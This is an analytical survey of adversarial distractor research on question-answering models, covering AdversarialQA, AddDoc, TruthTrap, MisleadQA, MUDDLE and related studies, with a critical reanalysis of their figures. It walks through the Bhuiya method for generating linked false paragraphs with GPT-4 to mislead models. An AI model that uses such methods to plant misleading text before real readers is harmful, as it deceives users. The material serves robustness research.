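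Expert checking doesn't remove every doubtful item either. In a later experiment, a worker asked which company Tesla worked for in Budapest. In the passage, he works at the Central Telegraph Office and then becomes chief electrician at the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The reference answer is the Central Telegraph Office, so the model's answer, the Budapest Telephone Exchange, counted as an error.

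That experiment, by Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, also shows how far a model's score on selected failures can be from its error rate. They randomly assigned workers to one of four RoBERTa models and paid a bonus for each question that the model got wrong, once an expert had confirmed the error. To stop a few prolific workers from dominating the result, they calculated an error rate for each worker and averaged the rates over all n workers:

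error rate = (1/n) Σ (confirmed errorsᵢ / questions askedᵢ)

The model trained only on SQuAD had an exact match score of 15.8 on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA. When workers tried to fool it live, they succeeded on only 20.7% of their questions. Its error rate would presumably be lower still on questions from people who weren't trying to fool it.

### When the scores still rank models

Bowman's argument is about absolute scores, and he treats comparing models as a separate matter. A test built from one model's failures can still rank other models if they are clearly stronger than that model and share a similar number of errors with it. If the number of shared errors differs a lot, a less accurate model can score higher. In the made-up example, a model that was 90% accurate but made unrelated errors would score about 90%, while the more accurate model scored 20%.

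Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, provide evidence for the first condition. They trained and tested 20 model designs from 2016 to 2020 on each of 32 datasets, then checked whether the designs ranked in a similar order on each. One dataset was ReCoRD, whose creators had removed every question that a 2018 model called SAN answered correctly. Designs stronger than SAN ranked in much the same order on ReCoRD as on SQuAD, but ReCoRD's ranking of weaker designs was unreliable. The evidence is indirect because ReCoRD's questions are fill-in-the-blank items that a program filtered afterwards, and because each design had trained on ReCoRD.

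By this standard, the BiDAF part should be a fair way to compare BERT with RoBERTa, since both are far stronger than BiDAF. RoBERTa scores about four points higher on it. The other two parts can't fairly show which model is better, because the questions in each were selected partly by using one of the two models.

The live attacks allow a check on whether AdversarialQA tracks progress. Each row below is a RoBERTa model.

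| Training data | F1 on the RoBERTa part | Fooled in live attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same plus 315,000 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same plus another 1.5 million | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The same models do better on both measures, but the sizes of the gains differ. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled the F1 score but made the model only slightly harder to fool. The first batch of machine-written questions added five points of F1 and halved the live error rate. A large gain on AdversarialQA may therefore mean that a model has learned that dataset's kind of question, and a model may improve substantially while gaining little on it. The last two models are tied on AdversarialQA, though workers fooled one of them more often.

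AdversarialQA scores are safest for ranking prompted models against similar models. Comparing text-davinci-003 with a fine-tuned T5 is riskier because the T5 was trained on SQuAD, like the models the workers tried to fool, and may share more of those models' errors.

### Telling hard questions from flawed ones

If some adversarial questions are informative and others are merely bad, it would help to separate them. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, tried to do this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates a skill β for each person or model and two properties of each question, its difficulty θ and its discriminability γ. The chance of a correct answer is

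P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The higher γ is, the more steeply that chance rises with skill, and the better the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. When γ is near zero, skill makes almost no difference. A good adversarial question is difficult and has a high γ. A difficult question with a low γ is probably flawed, because skilled answerers do hardly better on it than anyone else. Easy questions can also have a low γ, so a low γ alone doesn't show that a question is flawed. One of the lowest values was for a question about who could turn men to stone with a glance (Medusa).

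The questions were trivia with no passage to read, and they did not come from AdversarialQA. Writers composed them while retrieval systems and two language models, T5 and DistilBERT, tried to answer them live. Eight human teams and four machine systems, including ChatGPT, then answered 184 edited questions.

The question with the highest γ asked for the English city where a quiz show is filmed and where someone proposed a test of machine intelligence. Finding the answer, Manchester, requires combining two facts. A question at the other extreme asked about a 1987 song with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", a description many songs might fit. This kind of vagueness was common. Experienced trivia writers produced acceptable questions 57% of the time, compared with 38% for college students.

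People did much better than the machines. The best human team answered 79 questions correctly, compared with 21 for the machines. By estimated difficulty, 39% of the questions were hard only for machines, 36% were hard for both, 13% were hard only for people and 11% were easy for both. Of the 184 questions, 163 were missed by every machine and 81 by every human team. Many of the questions the machines missed were therefore also too hard for the people, though Sung and colleagues note that such questions may need unusual knowledge rather than being flawed.

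The size of the human lead is uncertain. If every machine missed 163 questions, ChatGPT answered at most 21 correctly, or 11%. But the paper gives its accuracy as 40%. The two figures may come from different sets of questions. The comparison dates from around 2023, and current models would very likely do far better.

The discriminability estimates are also shaky. The highest γ was only 0.193, with skill and difficulty ranging from −1 to 1. If the estimates were right, even the weakest answerer would have about a 40% chance of answering the hardest question correctly. The twelve answerers would then almost never all miss the same question, yet they did on 73 of the 184. With so few answerers, the estimates are better suited to flagging suspicious questions for a person to check than to deciding which questions are good.

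Applying the method to AdversarialQA would require many people and many models to answer each question. The three-person check cannot replace this because a flawed question could pass if one person guessed the reference answer.

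## Do distractors written for large language models work where the old ones fail?

They often do. An attack from 2019 had no effect on three language models, but false paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote in 2024 lowered the same models' F1 scores by 12 to 20 points and GPT-4's own score by up to 14. Later results are more mixed. Some reasoning models lost more than half their score when given misleading paragraphs, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost almost nothing when a misleading statement appeared next to a plain statement of the answer.

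### AddDoc stops working

SQuAD questions need only one passage, but HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, asks multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, only two of which contain the necessary facts. Researchers soon found that models could often answer without combining facts, probably because the sentence with the answer shares keywords with the question. In 2019 Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal built AddDoc to catch models that did this. It starts from the titles and answer of the two necessary paragraphs and changes names and other words to produce decoy paragraphs that resemble the question but concern something else.

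Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe AddDoc as the most successful attack on models fine-tuned on HotpotQA. They tested it with 2,000 questions on three models prompted with a few solved examples. Under the attack, F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Meta's Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for its Llama-2-70B, both from 2023. It stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. With this many questions, a true loss of more than two or three points would probably have shown up.

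This is surprising, because single AddSent-style sentences had lowered prompted GPT models' scores by about 17 points. Bhuiya and colleagues think AddDoc's paragraphs are too isolated. A decoy paragraph shares no names with any other paragraph, so a model that follows names from one paragraph to the next never reaches it. The format may also matter, because a HotpotQA question already comes with eight irrelevant paragraphs, and one more changes the task less than a first decoy does in a short SQuAD passage.

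The result doesn't mean that these models combine facts properly. Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 on questions for which other researchers had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs, compared with 68.7 on ordinary questions. On another sample, Bhuiya and colleagues asked it each question whole and also as two separate halves. For about a fifth of the whole questions it answered correctly, it got at least one half wrong. Earlier work had found that share to be close to 50% for fine-tuned models. Some of these answers may come from memory, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, but the model could evidently avoid the intended reasoning in ways that AddDoc doesn't block.

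### How GPT-4 builds a false chain

Bhuiya and colleagues designed an attack that gives the model a complete but wrong line of reasoning. One of their questions is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games.

1. Split the question. The first half asks which arena it was. The second asks how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, the answer to the first half, can seat. The method relies on an existing set of HotpotQA questions that people had already split this way.

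2. Change one detail. A program uses the grammar of the question to find what it is mainly about, here the arena, and leaves that alone. It then looks for a word that modifies something else and replaces it. "Home games" becomes "playoff games". RoBERTa proposes the substitutes for ordinary words, and GPT-4 invents the substitutes for names.

3. Remove the link. The program blanks out the name of the real arena in the second half, which leaves room for a different one.

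4. Write the paragraphs. GPT-4 makes up an answer to each altered half and writes a paragraph around it in the style of Wikipedia. One paragraph has the Maineiacs playing their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. The other gives that arena room for 4,500 spectators.

5. Swap them in. The false paragraphs replace irrelevant ones, so the model still gets ten.

The two real paragraphs remain in place. They state that the team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée and that the building seats 3,677. The false paragraphs are just as easy to follow to the wrong answer, 4,500, and only the word "playoff" marks them as distractors.

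GPT-4 gave wrong answers on items it had helped to write. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 combat driving game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter* and the answer is Adam Dawes. The false paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 game by Atari, and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

The table gives F1 before and after the attack, averaged over items with two and with four false paragraphs. Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, a pretrained transformer for long texts, on HotpotQA. They gave the other models a prompt with solved examples.

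| Model | Original paragraphs | With false paragraphs | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |

Scores fell further with more false paragraphs. GPT-3.5 lost about 21 points with two and 35 with four. Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4 separately on 250 items because of the cost. Its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-4 was clearly more resistant than GPT-3.5, but with four false paragraphs it still missed more than twice as many points as without them.

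The prompts already included instructions to break each question into smaller ones and answer those first. Two further techniques helped little. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer reduced the loss by about three points for Llama-2-13B and about one for Llama-2-70B. A more explicit instruction reduced the loss by two points for the 13B model but increased it by almost five for the 70B model.

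### What a linked chain adds

On its own, a paragraph about the Maple Leaf Arena's capacity is easy to dismiss because nothing connects that arena to the Maineiacs, and a paragraph about the team's playoff games is harmless because it doesn't give a number of seats. Together, they answer every part of the question. A model that accepts the wrong arena can then give the wrong number even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

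Bhuiya and colleagues measured how much the link between false paragraphs mattered by mixing paragraphs from different false chains, so that they no longer led to one another. In another condition, they used only paragraphs made from the second half of the question, such as the one on the arena's capacity. The table shows the F1 points lost, rounded. The questions differ somewhat from column to column.

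| Model | Linked paragraphs | Unlinked paragraphs | Second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixtral | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 18 | 23 | 24 |

The link roughly doubled the loss for Llama-2-13B. For Llama-2-70B and Mixtral it added only three or four points, and for GPT-3.5 it added nothing. Most of the loss in the larger models therefore occurs even without a complete chain, although Bhuiya and colleagues treat the chain as the main reason their attack works.

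The last column supports their case more strongly. All four prompted models lost less when the false paragraphs covered only the second half of the question, while Longformer lost more. These paragraphs contain a possible answer in wording close to the question's, which would attract a model that matches words. This fits the evidence from AddSent that fine-tuning on one dataset encourages word matching. The prompted models seem more sensitive to whether the false paragraphs supported the whole question.

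In the second-half condition, which Bhuiya and colleagues consider the closest to AddDoc, the prompted models still lost 8 to 16 points, compared with none under AddDoc. Something other than the chain must account for that gap. GPT-4's paragraphs may be better decoys, since they are fluent and differ from the question in only one small detail, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Is the attack fair?

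The AddDoc and false-chain experiments used different questions and apparently different prompts. On clean questions, Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 in the first and 67.7 in the second, and Mixtral scored 58.0 and 68.1. The false-chain experiment used step-by-step reasoning prompts, but the AddDoc experiment probably didn't. Llama-2-13B's clean score in the AddDoc experiment was 50.3, which is closer to the 50.8 it got with a plain prompt than to the 47.9 it got with a step-by-step one.

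The prompt could affect how well the attack works. If a model first works out which arena the team played in, it will look for a paragraph that answers that smaller question, and GPT-4 wrote a distractor that does. A model that answers in one step might never follow the false chain. Ruling out an effect of the prompt would require running both attacks on the same questions with the same prompt.

False paragraphs might also contradict the real ones, and a wrong answer would then not reflect a weakness in the model. Bhuiya and colleagues read 100 of the items in which a name had changed and found no contradictions. They also read all 132 items in which an ordinary word had changed and discarded the 13 that contained a contradiction.

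By their count, 547 items had a changed name, so the safer type should dominate the results. The scores suggest the opposite. On clean paragraphs, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9 on the name items, 77.8 on the others and 77.2 overall, which puts the share of the others at

(77.2 − 72.9) / (77.8 − 72.9) ≈ 88%

The other models' scores imply between 84% and 86%. The two counts may have been swapped, in which case many items of the riskier type may have gone unread. This would weaken the result but not overturn it, because even if a tenth of all items were contradictory and GPT-3.5 got every one wrong, that would explain at most 8 of the 24.5 points it lost.

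The Maineiacs item is a borderline case. A hockey team plays some of its playoff games at home, so a reader who knows the sport might wonder whether the two arenas conflict. The real paragraph still answers the question as asked, but the altered detail doesn't rule out the false arena as firmly as "Champ Bowl" rules out a Super Bowl.

Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 of the questions to five people with at least some college education. The participants saw only the relevant sentences from the real and false paragraphs and chose among four or five options. Their average accuracy was 70.6%. Reports of a contradiction counted as wrong answers, which lowered the score somewhat. At least one of the five participants was right on 95.9% of the questions.

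Bhuiya and colleagues conclude from this that the false paragraphs don't affect people. The study can't support that, because nobody answered the same questions without the false paragraphs. The 95.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because at least one of five people guessing at random among four options would be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The contradiction reports are better evidence that the items are sound. At most two of the five participants reported a contradiction on any one question, and when the researchers checked the five questions with two reports, they found a real contradiction in only one.

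Most of the questions can therefore be answered, but they are probably tricky for people too, as some participants told the researchers. How much worse the models do than people is unknown.

### Do reasoning models resist distractors?

Reasoning models ought to be better at noticing a detail like "playoff". In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets, with and without irrelevant text in the prompt. The datasets cover reading, mathematics, science, logic, social bias and the use of software tools. Some of the irrelevant text was random, either unrelated documents or old chats. The rest was hard negatives, which are texts on the question's topic that don't help answer it.

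For the reading questions, the hard negatives came from the datasets themselves. For most of the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a long document meant to make the problem harder without changing the answer. A language model then checked that each document was consistent with the question and didn't give away or imply the answer. This filtering removed 2.7% of the items and left 2,766.

The table shows the scores on two datasets that, like HotpotQA, require facts from several texts. Each cell gives the score without distractors, then the score with hard negatives.

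| Model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 → 37.4 | 84.0 → 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 → 45.5 | 77.0 → 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 → 64.3 | 77.0 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 75.0 → 22.2 | 65.0 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 70.0 → 16.2 | 75.8 → 29.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, 8 billion | 60.0 → 8.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 |

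The ability to reason didn't protect these models from hard negatives. Random documents did much less harm to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, lowering its score by two or three points on each dataset. The content of the hard negatives therefore hurt it more than extra text alone.

The exact figures are doubtful, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, start seven points apart on MultihopRAG, yet Gemini loses 51 points and gpt-oss fewer than 5. Two capable models seem unlikely to differ so much in their ability to ignore a paragraph. Gemini's result is even stranger because on many of the datasets a model gets credit if any of up to eight attempts is right. In a later experiment with what seems to be the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same distractors, Lee and colleagues list starting scores of 46.5 and 61.0 instead of the earlier 22.2 and 28.0.

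The paper's most quoted figure, a performance drop of up to 80%, is for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and depends on an unusual average. Lee and colleagues combine the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest one. With hard negatives, the model scored 0.8 on a customer-service task, and this one score lowered the average from 32.4 to 6.3. An ordinary mean of the same scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

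The documents that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote are more like Bhuiya and colleagues' false paragraphs. Their effect varied with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score fell from 70.2 to 35.2 on a set of hard logic problems and from 84.4 to 69.8 on graduate-level science questions. On competition mathematics it lost only 4.5 points, while DeepSeek R1 lost almost 35. Lee and colleagues chose the logic problems because a model has to solve them from the information supplied. A misleading document may do more harm there than in a mathematics problem, which is only a few sentences long and easy to tell apart from a long essay.

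### Does longer reasoning help or hurt?

Lee and colleagues had the models answer each question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. On MuSiQue without distractors, longer answers were more accurate. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset in this experiment.

The comparison is within each question, so the link between longer reasoning and errors isn't simply due to hard questions producing long answers. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the errors. A model that treats a false paragraph as plausible may keep switching between two answers, and that confusion would lengthen its reasoning. In a related analysis, distractors more similar to the question went with longer reasoning and lower accuracy, which fits either explanation. A better test would fix the amount of reasoning in advance,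 as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they studied abstention.

It is also unclear whether reasoning models are easier or harder to distract than other models, because all seven models in the study were reasoning models. Testing this would require running the same model on the same passages with reasoning switched on and off.

Training helped more than prompting. When Lee and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on other questions with distractors, rewarding only correct answers, its MuSiQue score with hard negatives rose from 8.1 to 34.3, still far below its original clean score of 60.0. A prompt designed for searching through long texts raised the score only to 13.1. The BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained had learned to avoid one particular kind of distractor. The DeepSeek model must have learned something more general, because its training distractors came from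 a different source than the ones in MuSiQue.

Adding a reward for quoting the useful part of the text further raised the average score across all datasets, but not the MuSiQue score. Such results suggest that the models probably have some ability to separate evidence from decoys, but ordinary training may give them little practice at it.

### True statements that answer a different question

GPT-4's false paragraphs contain invented facts. A distractor can also be true, such as a correct statement about the wrong year. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with two true statements. One, the explanation, supports the right answer. The other, the hint, is on the same topic but points to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted the questions and statements from Wikipedia pages, and two annotators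 corrected them and rewrote hints that weren't misleading enough.

One question is which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. According to the explanation, he married Josephine, a Swiss student, in 1914. The hint is that he married Margaret Egert, a German student, in 1931, but it leaves out that this was his second marriage.

Hints cut accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points across nine models. In English, average accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.8%, so the models lost about half of their right answers. But the prompt in that condition contained only the question and the hint, with nothing to support the right answer, whereas an AddSent passage always contains the answer. A model that hadn't learned about Josephine in training had no way to find the answer. This condition mostly tests whether the hint overrides what a model learned in training.

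An additional experiment supplied both statements, so it resembles AddSent much more closely. The table gives accuracy in English with the explanation alone and with the hint added.

| Model | Explanation | Explanation and hint | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.5% | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2% | 94.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.7% | 90.2% | 7.5 |
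| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 81.8% | 16.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 97.5% | 77.2% | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 97.8% | 74.7% | 23.1 |
| Command R7B, 7 billion | 93.6% | 69.3% | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.9% | 57.3% | 35.6 |

The models lost about 14.5 points on average, but few lost close to that amount. The hints barely affected GPT-4o and Claude, while Llama 3.1 lost more than a third of its correct answers. With the explanation alone, all nine models scored within six points of one another, so a test without distractors would barely have separated them. The Farsi results look similar, with Claude at 99.1% and Llama at 61.8% when given both statements.

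The results for the best models are less reassuring for two reasons. First, the explanation usually states the answer outright, whereas in HotpotQA the model has to combine information from two paragraphs to find it. Second, Claude drafted the material, which may have given Claude an advantage, though this can't explain GPT-4o's score.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) separated true distractors from false ones. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and one statement gives the correct amount. A true distractor gives the 2016 amount with the correct year, while a false distractor gives the same amount but dates it to 2015. Both distractors point to the same wrong option. The model can also answer that it doesn't have enough information.

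The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off where a model had it. When the correct statement was present, the true distractor led the models to the wrong option in 0.9% of cases on average, and the false one in 21.0%. Without the correct statement, the rates were 29.3% and 75.4%. The true distractor corresponds to AddSent, whose added sentences concern a different event or person. By this measure, the weakness to such distractors has nearly disappeared even in small models.

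That is hard to reconcile with TruthTrap. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 35.6 points when given TruthTrap's hints, but chose the wrong option only 0.1% of the time when given a true distractor in MisleadQA. The way Wang and colleagues selected questions probably explains much of the difference. For each model, they counted only the questions it had already answered correctly without any added text, which for Llama was 445 of 959. On those questions, the model's memory and the correct statement agree, so a distractor has to overcome both. In TruthTrap, Llama could correctly answer only 36% of the English questions beforehand and often had only the explanation to rely on.

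The wording also differs. Every statement in MisleadQA spells out its year, place or subject, which makes a mismatch easy to see. With the hint about Jamalzadeh's marriage in 1931, the reader has to work out that an earlier marriage makes it irrelevant. A model that makes few errors on explicit mismatches may still make many on the ones that annotators have made subtle.

The 21.0% for false statements doesn't really measure misreading, because if two sentences give different amounts for the 2015 wage, the text alone can't settle which is right. The models chose the false amount in 38.1% of cases when it came first and in 3.9% when the correct amount came first. A model that simply followed its memory would have shown no such difference.

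Bhuiya and colleagues' paragraphs fall between these two kinds. The claim about the Maineiacs' playoff games is false, but it doesn't contradict the real paragraphs, and a careful reader can reject it using the question alone. The attack probably works better than MisleadQA's true distractors because the mismatch is one easily missed word and the model has to find the answer in two steps.

### New distractors for SQuAD itself

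These experiments all moved away from SQuAD. *Power in Numbers* (2024) is a closer successor to AddSent. It used GPT-3.5 to write five distractor sentences for each SQuAD 1.1 question, prompted with a few handmade examples that followed Jia and Liang's method. A filter threw out any reply that contained the correct answer or the wrong number of sentences, which removed 15% of the evaluation questions. The remaining sentences went into the training data and the test passages, with one to five at the start of each test passage.

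This method replaces AddSent's grammar rules and crowdworkers with one request to a language model, so anyone could now produce such a test cheaply. But the filter can miss a sentence that leaves out the reference answer and still answers the question in a different way. Jia and Liang used people to catch such cases. The project was also meant to make a fine-tuned model more robust, so it doesn't show how a current prompted model would do on these passages.

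Distractors that aren't fitted to the model may be too weak for that job anyway. In preliminary experiments, *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that distractors from fixed templates or document searches often lowered the performance of advanced models such as GPT-4o by less than 5%. The paper therefore used a program to search many possible distracting texts, with the model's own behaviour determining which to develop further. AddSent's worst-of-five rule was a small version of the same idea. A longer search is more likely to find text that misleads even a strong model, so the results indicate how badly a model can fail, not how often a reader should expect it to.

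## Is the distractor to blame, or any change to the passage?

Misleading content probably causes most of the drop in accuracy, but the evidence is less clear than the largest published drops suggest. In one test, documents on the question's topic lowered a model's accuracy by three or four points more than unrelated documents of similar length. In another, ordinary edits to Wikipedia passages lowered fine-tuned models' scores by about 1%. Some papers report much larger drops from rewording, but researchers built those test sets from cases where models had failed.

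### Three explanations for a drop

A distractor adds misleading content to a passage, makes it longer, and alters the wording around the answer, for example by separating a pronoun from the name it refers to. A model that does worse afterwards could be reacting to any of these changes.

A tester can measure the effect of length by adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, and the effect of wording by rephrasing the passage without adding a rival answer. If a distractor lowers scores more than either change does, its content causes the extra drop. The tester can also check whether the new wrong answers come from the added sentence. Jia and Liang found that nearly all of them did, so the distractor was almost certainly to blame for the 2017 models' new errors.

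Length is unlikely to explain the errors on AddSent, which adds one sentence to a paragraph. It is a more plausible explanation when the distractors are whole documents.

### Unrelated documents of the same length

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested length and content separately. It gave models 270 human-written questions about 85 long documents, such as reports and manuals. Models saw each question with its source document alone or with two or four others, which were either on the same topic as the source or unrelated to it.

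A search program found the related documents. A language model then tried to answer the question from each document's title and abstract. The team removed any that gave the answer away, and a person checked the rest. The unrelated documents were the related documents of other questions, so both groups came from the same pool and had 10 to 40 pages each.

The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model marked correct.

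| Model | Source alone | Two unrelated | Two related | Four unrelated | Four related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

For gpt-5-mini, two unrelated documents made no real difference and four lowered the score by 1.5 points. Two related documents lowered it by 3.0 points more than two unrelated ones (8 of 270 questions), and four related documents by 4.1 points more than four unrelated ones (11 of 270). If relatedness had no effect, a gap this large in the combined two- and four-document results would arise about 1.6% of the time.

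The evidence from the other two models is weaker. With four documents, gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better when they were related than when they were unrelated, and it lost little in any condition. With two documents, grok-4.3 showed no penalty for related ones. With four, unrelated documents lowered its score by 3.7 points, and related ones lowered it by 2.5 points more. For that model, length seems to have mattered at least as much as content. Across all six comparisons, related documents lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points more than unrelated ones did.

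Luo and colleagues base their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing a model that way makes an effect easier to find. A simple correction for testing three models raises the p-value from 1.6% to 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. They also ran each condition only once and describe the result as directional.

Prompts with related documents were also longer than those with unrelated ones, by about 11% in characters when there were two documents and 6% when there were four. This probably matters little. Going from two unrelated documents to four added about 111,500 characters and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra 28,000 characters in the two-document prompts would lower it by about half a point, and the extra 21,000 in the four-document prompts by less.

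These documents are also milder distractors than AddSent's, because they share a topic with the question but nobody wrote them to contain a tempting wrong answer. The experiment therefore measures the harm from related material in general. Even if that harm is small, a sentence written to mislead could still have a large effect. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from abstentions, because the prompt allowed the reply "Not answerable" and the judge counted refusals as wrong.

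### The number and position of distractors

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small language models with fully public training data. They gave a model with 1.9 billion parameters questions from SQuAD and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each prompt contained a 200-word excerpt with the answer, taken from the model's training data, and up to four distractors of the same length. Each distractor was a random excerpt from the training document that best matched the question without containing the answer.

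The model answered 55% of SQuAD questions correctly when given only the answer excerpt. When distractors were placed between the excerpt and the question, accuracy fell to 48% with one distractor, 44% with two and 37% with four. When the excerpt was next to the question, accuracy was 50%, 48% and 46% for the same numbers of distractors. The model did worst when the excerpt had distractors on both sides.

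More distractors also made the prompt longer, and Gu and colleagues didn't test unrelated text of the same length, so either the distractors or the added length could have caused the decline. The effect of position is clearer, because reordering the same excerpts changed accuracy by nine points when there were four distractors. AddSent puts its sentence at the end of the passage, so in a prompt that ends with the question, the distractor comes between the answer and the question. This order is less favorable for nanochat, though one sentence is far less of an obstacle than 800 words.

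This model is too small to represent current ones. It answered only 17% of the SQuAD questions correctly from memory. The three much stronger models in MUDDLE lost at most six or seven points with four documents of 10 to 40 pages each.

### Ordinary edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's edit history offers a way to change a passage's wording without designing an attack. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, searched the history of each article in the SQuAD development sets for the exact paragraph that SQuAD uses, and replaced it with its version from the next revision. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose reference answers all still appeared in the new text.

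They tested 42 models, including 16 fine-tuned encoders, the type of transformer that includes BERT and RoBERTa. On SQuAD 1.1, the encoders lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1. On SQuAD 2.0, they lost between 0.4% and 1.5% overall, and the largest loss on answerable questions was 3.1%. By this measure, ordinary rewording hardly affects fine-tuned models.

The kind of edit didn't predict which revisions caused errors. Small corrections to grammar and phrasing were the most common edits in the failures, but they were about as common in passages that every encoder handled correctly. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence with the answer was unchanged for only 34.5% of answerable questions that an encoder began to get wrong, compared with 71.5% of questions that all the encoders kept getting right.

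Some revisions also added distractors by accident. One SQuAD question asks which Goldman Sachs chief executive attended the University of Chicago, and the paragraph names Jon Corzine. A later editor added other financiers, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 both answered correctly with the old paragraph but chose the chief operating officer with the new one. He closely resembles an AddSent distractor because he worked at the right company but in a different job. The edit history is therefore an imperfect control for wording, because some of the drop in performance comes from new misleading content.

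### How collecting failures enlarges the drop

The paper's most striking figure, a loss of up to 28.28%, comes from two separate challenge sets, with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues made these sets by collecting questions that at least one encoder had answered correctly with one version of the passage and incorrectly with the other.

A program also chose which passage in each pair to call the original. It counted the encoder failures in each direction and kept the direction with more failures. The "original" can therefore be the newer text, so the challenge sets don't measure how later edits affect a model.

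Selecting questions this way enlarges the drop even if the edits do little harm on average. For example, if edits to 1,000 passages make a model lose 20 right answers and gain 18, its accuracy falls by 0.2 points. If only the 100 questions on which at least one of several models lost its right answer are then kept, most of the 18 gains disappear from the test, while the 20 losses make up a fifth of it. The actual results follow this pattern, with DeBERTa-Large losing 0.5% of its F1 on the full SQuAD 1.1 set and 15.2% on the challenge set.

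The selection did not use the language models, so their results are more informative. All 26 other models lost points on both sets. If their errors had been unrelated to those of the encoders, their gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out, so passages that mislead BERT and its relatives evidently tend to mislead other models too. The table gives inclusion-match scores for some of these models, with the relative loss in brackets. Inclusion match counts a reply as correct if it contains a reference answer.

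| Model | Questions from SQuAD 1.1 | Questions from SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 (−7.8%) | 80.1 → 75.1 (−6.2%) |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 90.2 → 82.9 (−8.1%) | 51.4 → 49.1 (−4.4%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.6 → 68.4 (−13.0%) | 61.3 → 54.1 (−11.8%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.0 → 81.2 (−7.8%) | 76.0 → 66.7 (−12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 92.3 → 81.6 (−11.6%) | 80.5 → 74.2 (−7.9%) |
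| Falcon, 7 billion | 53.4 → 50.0 (−6.4%) | 32.8 → 23.5 (−28.3%) |
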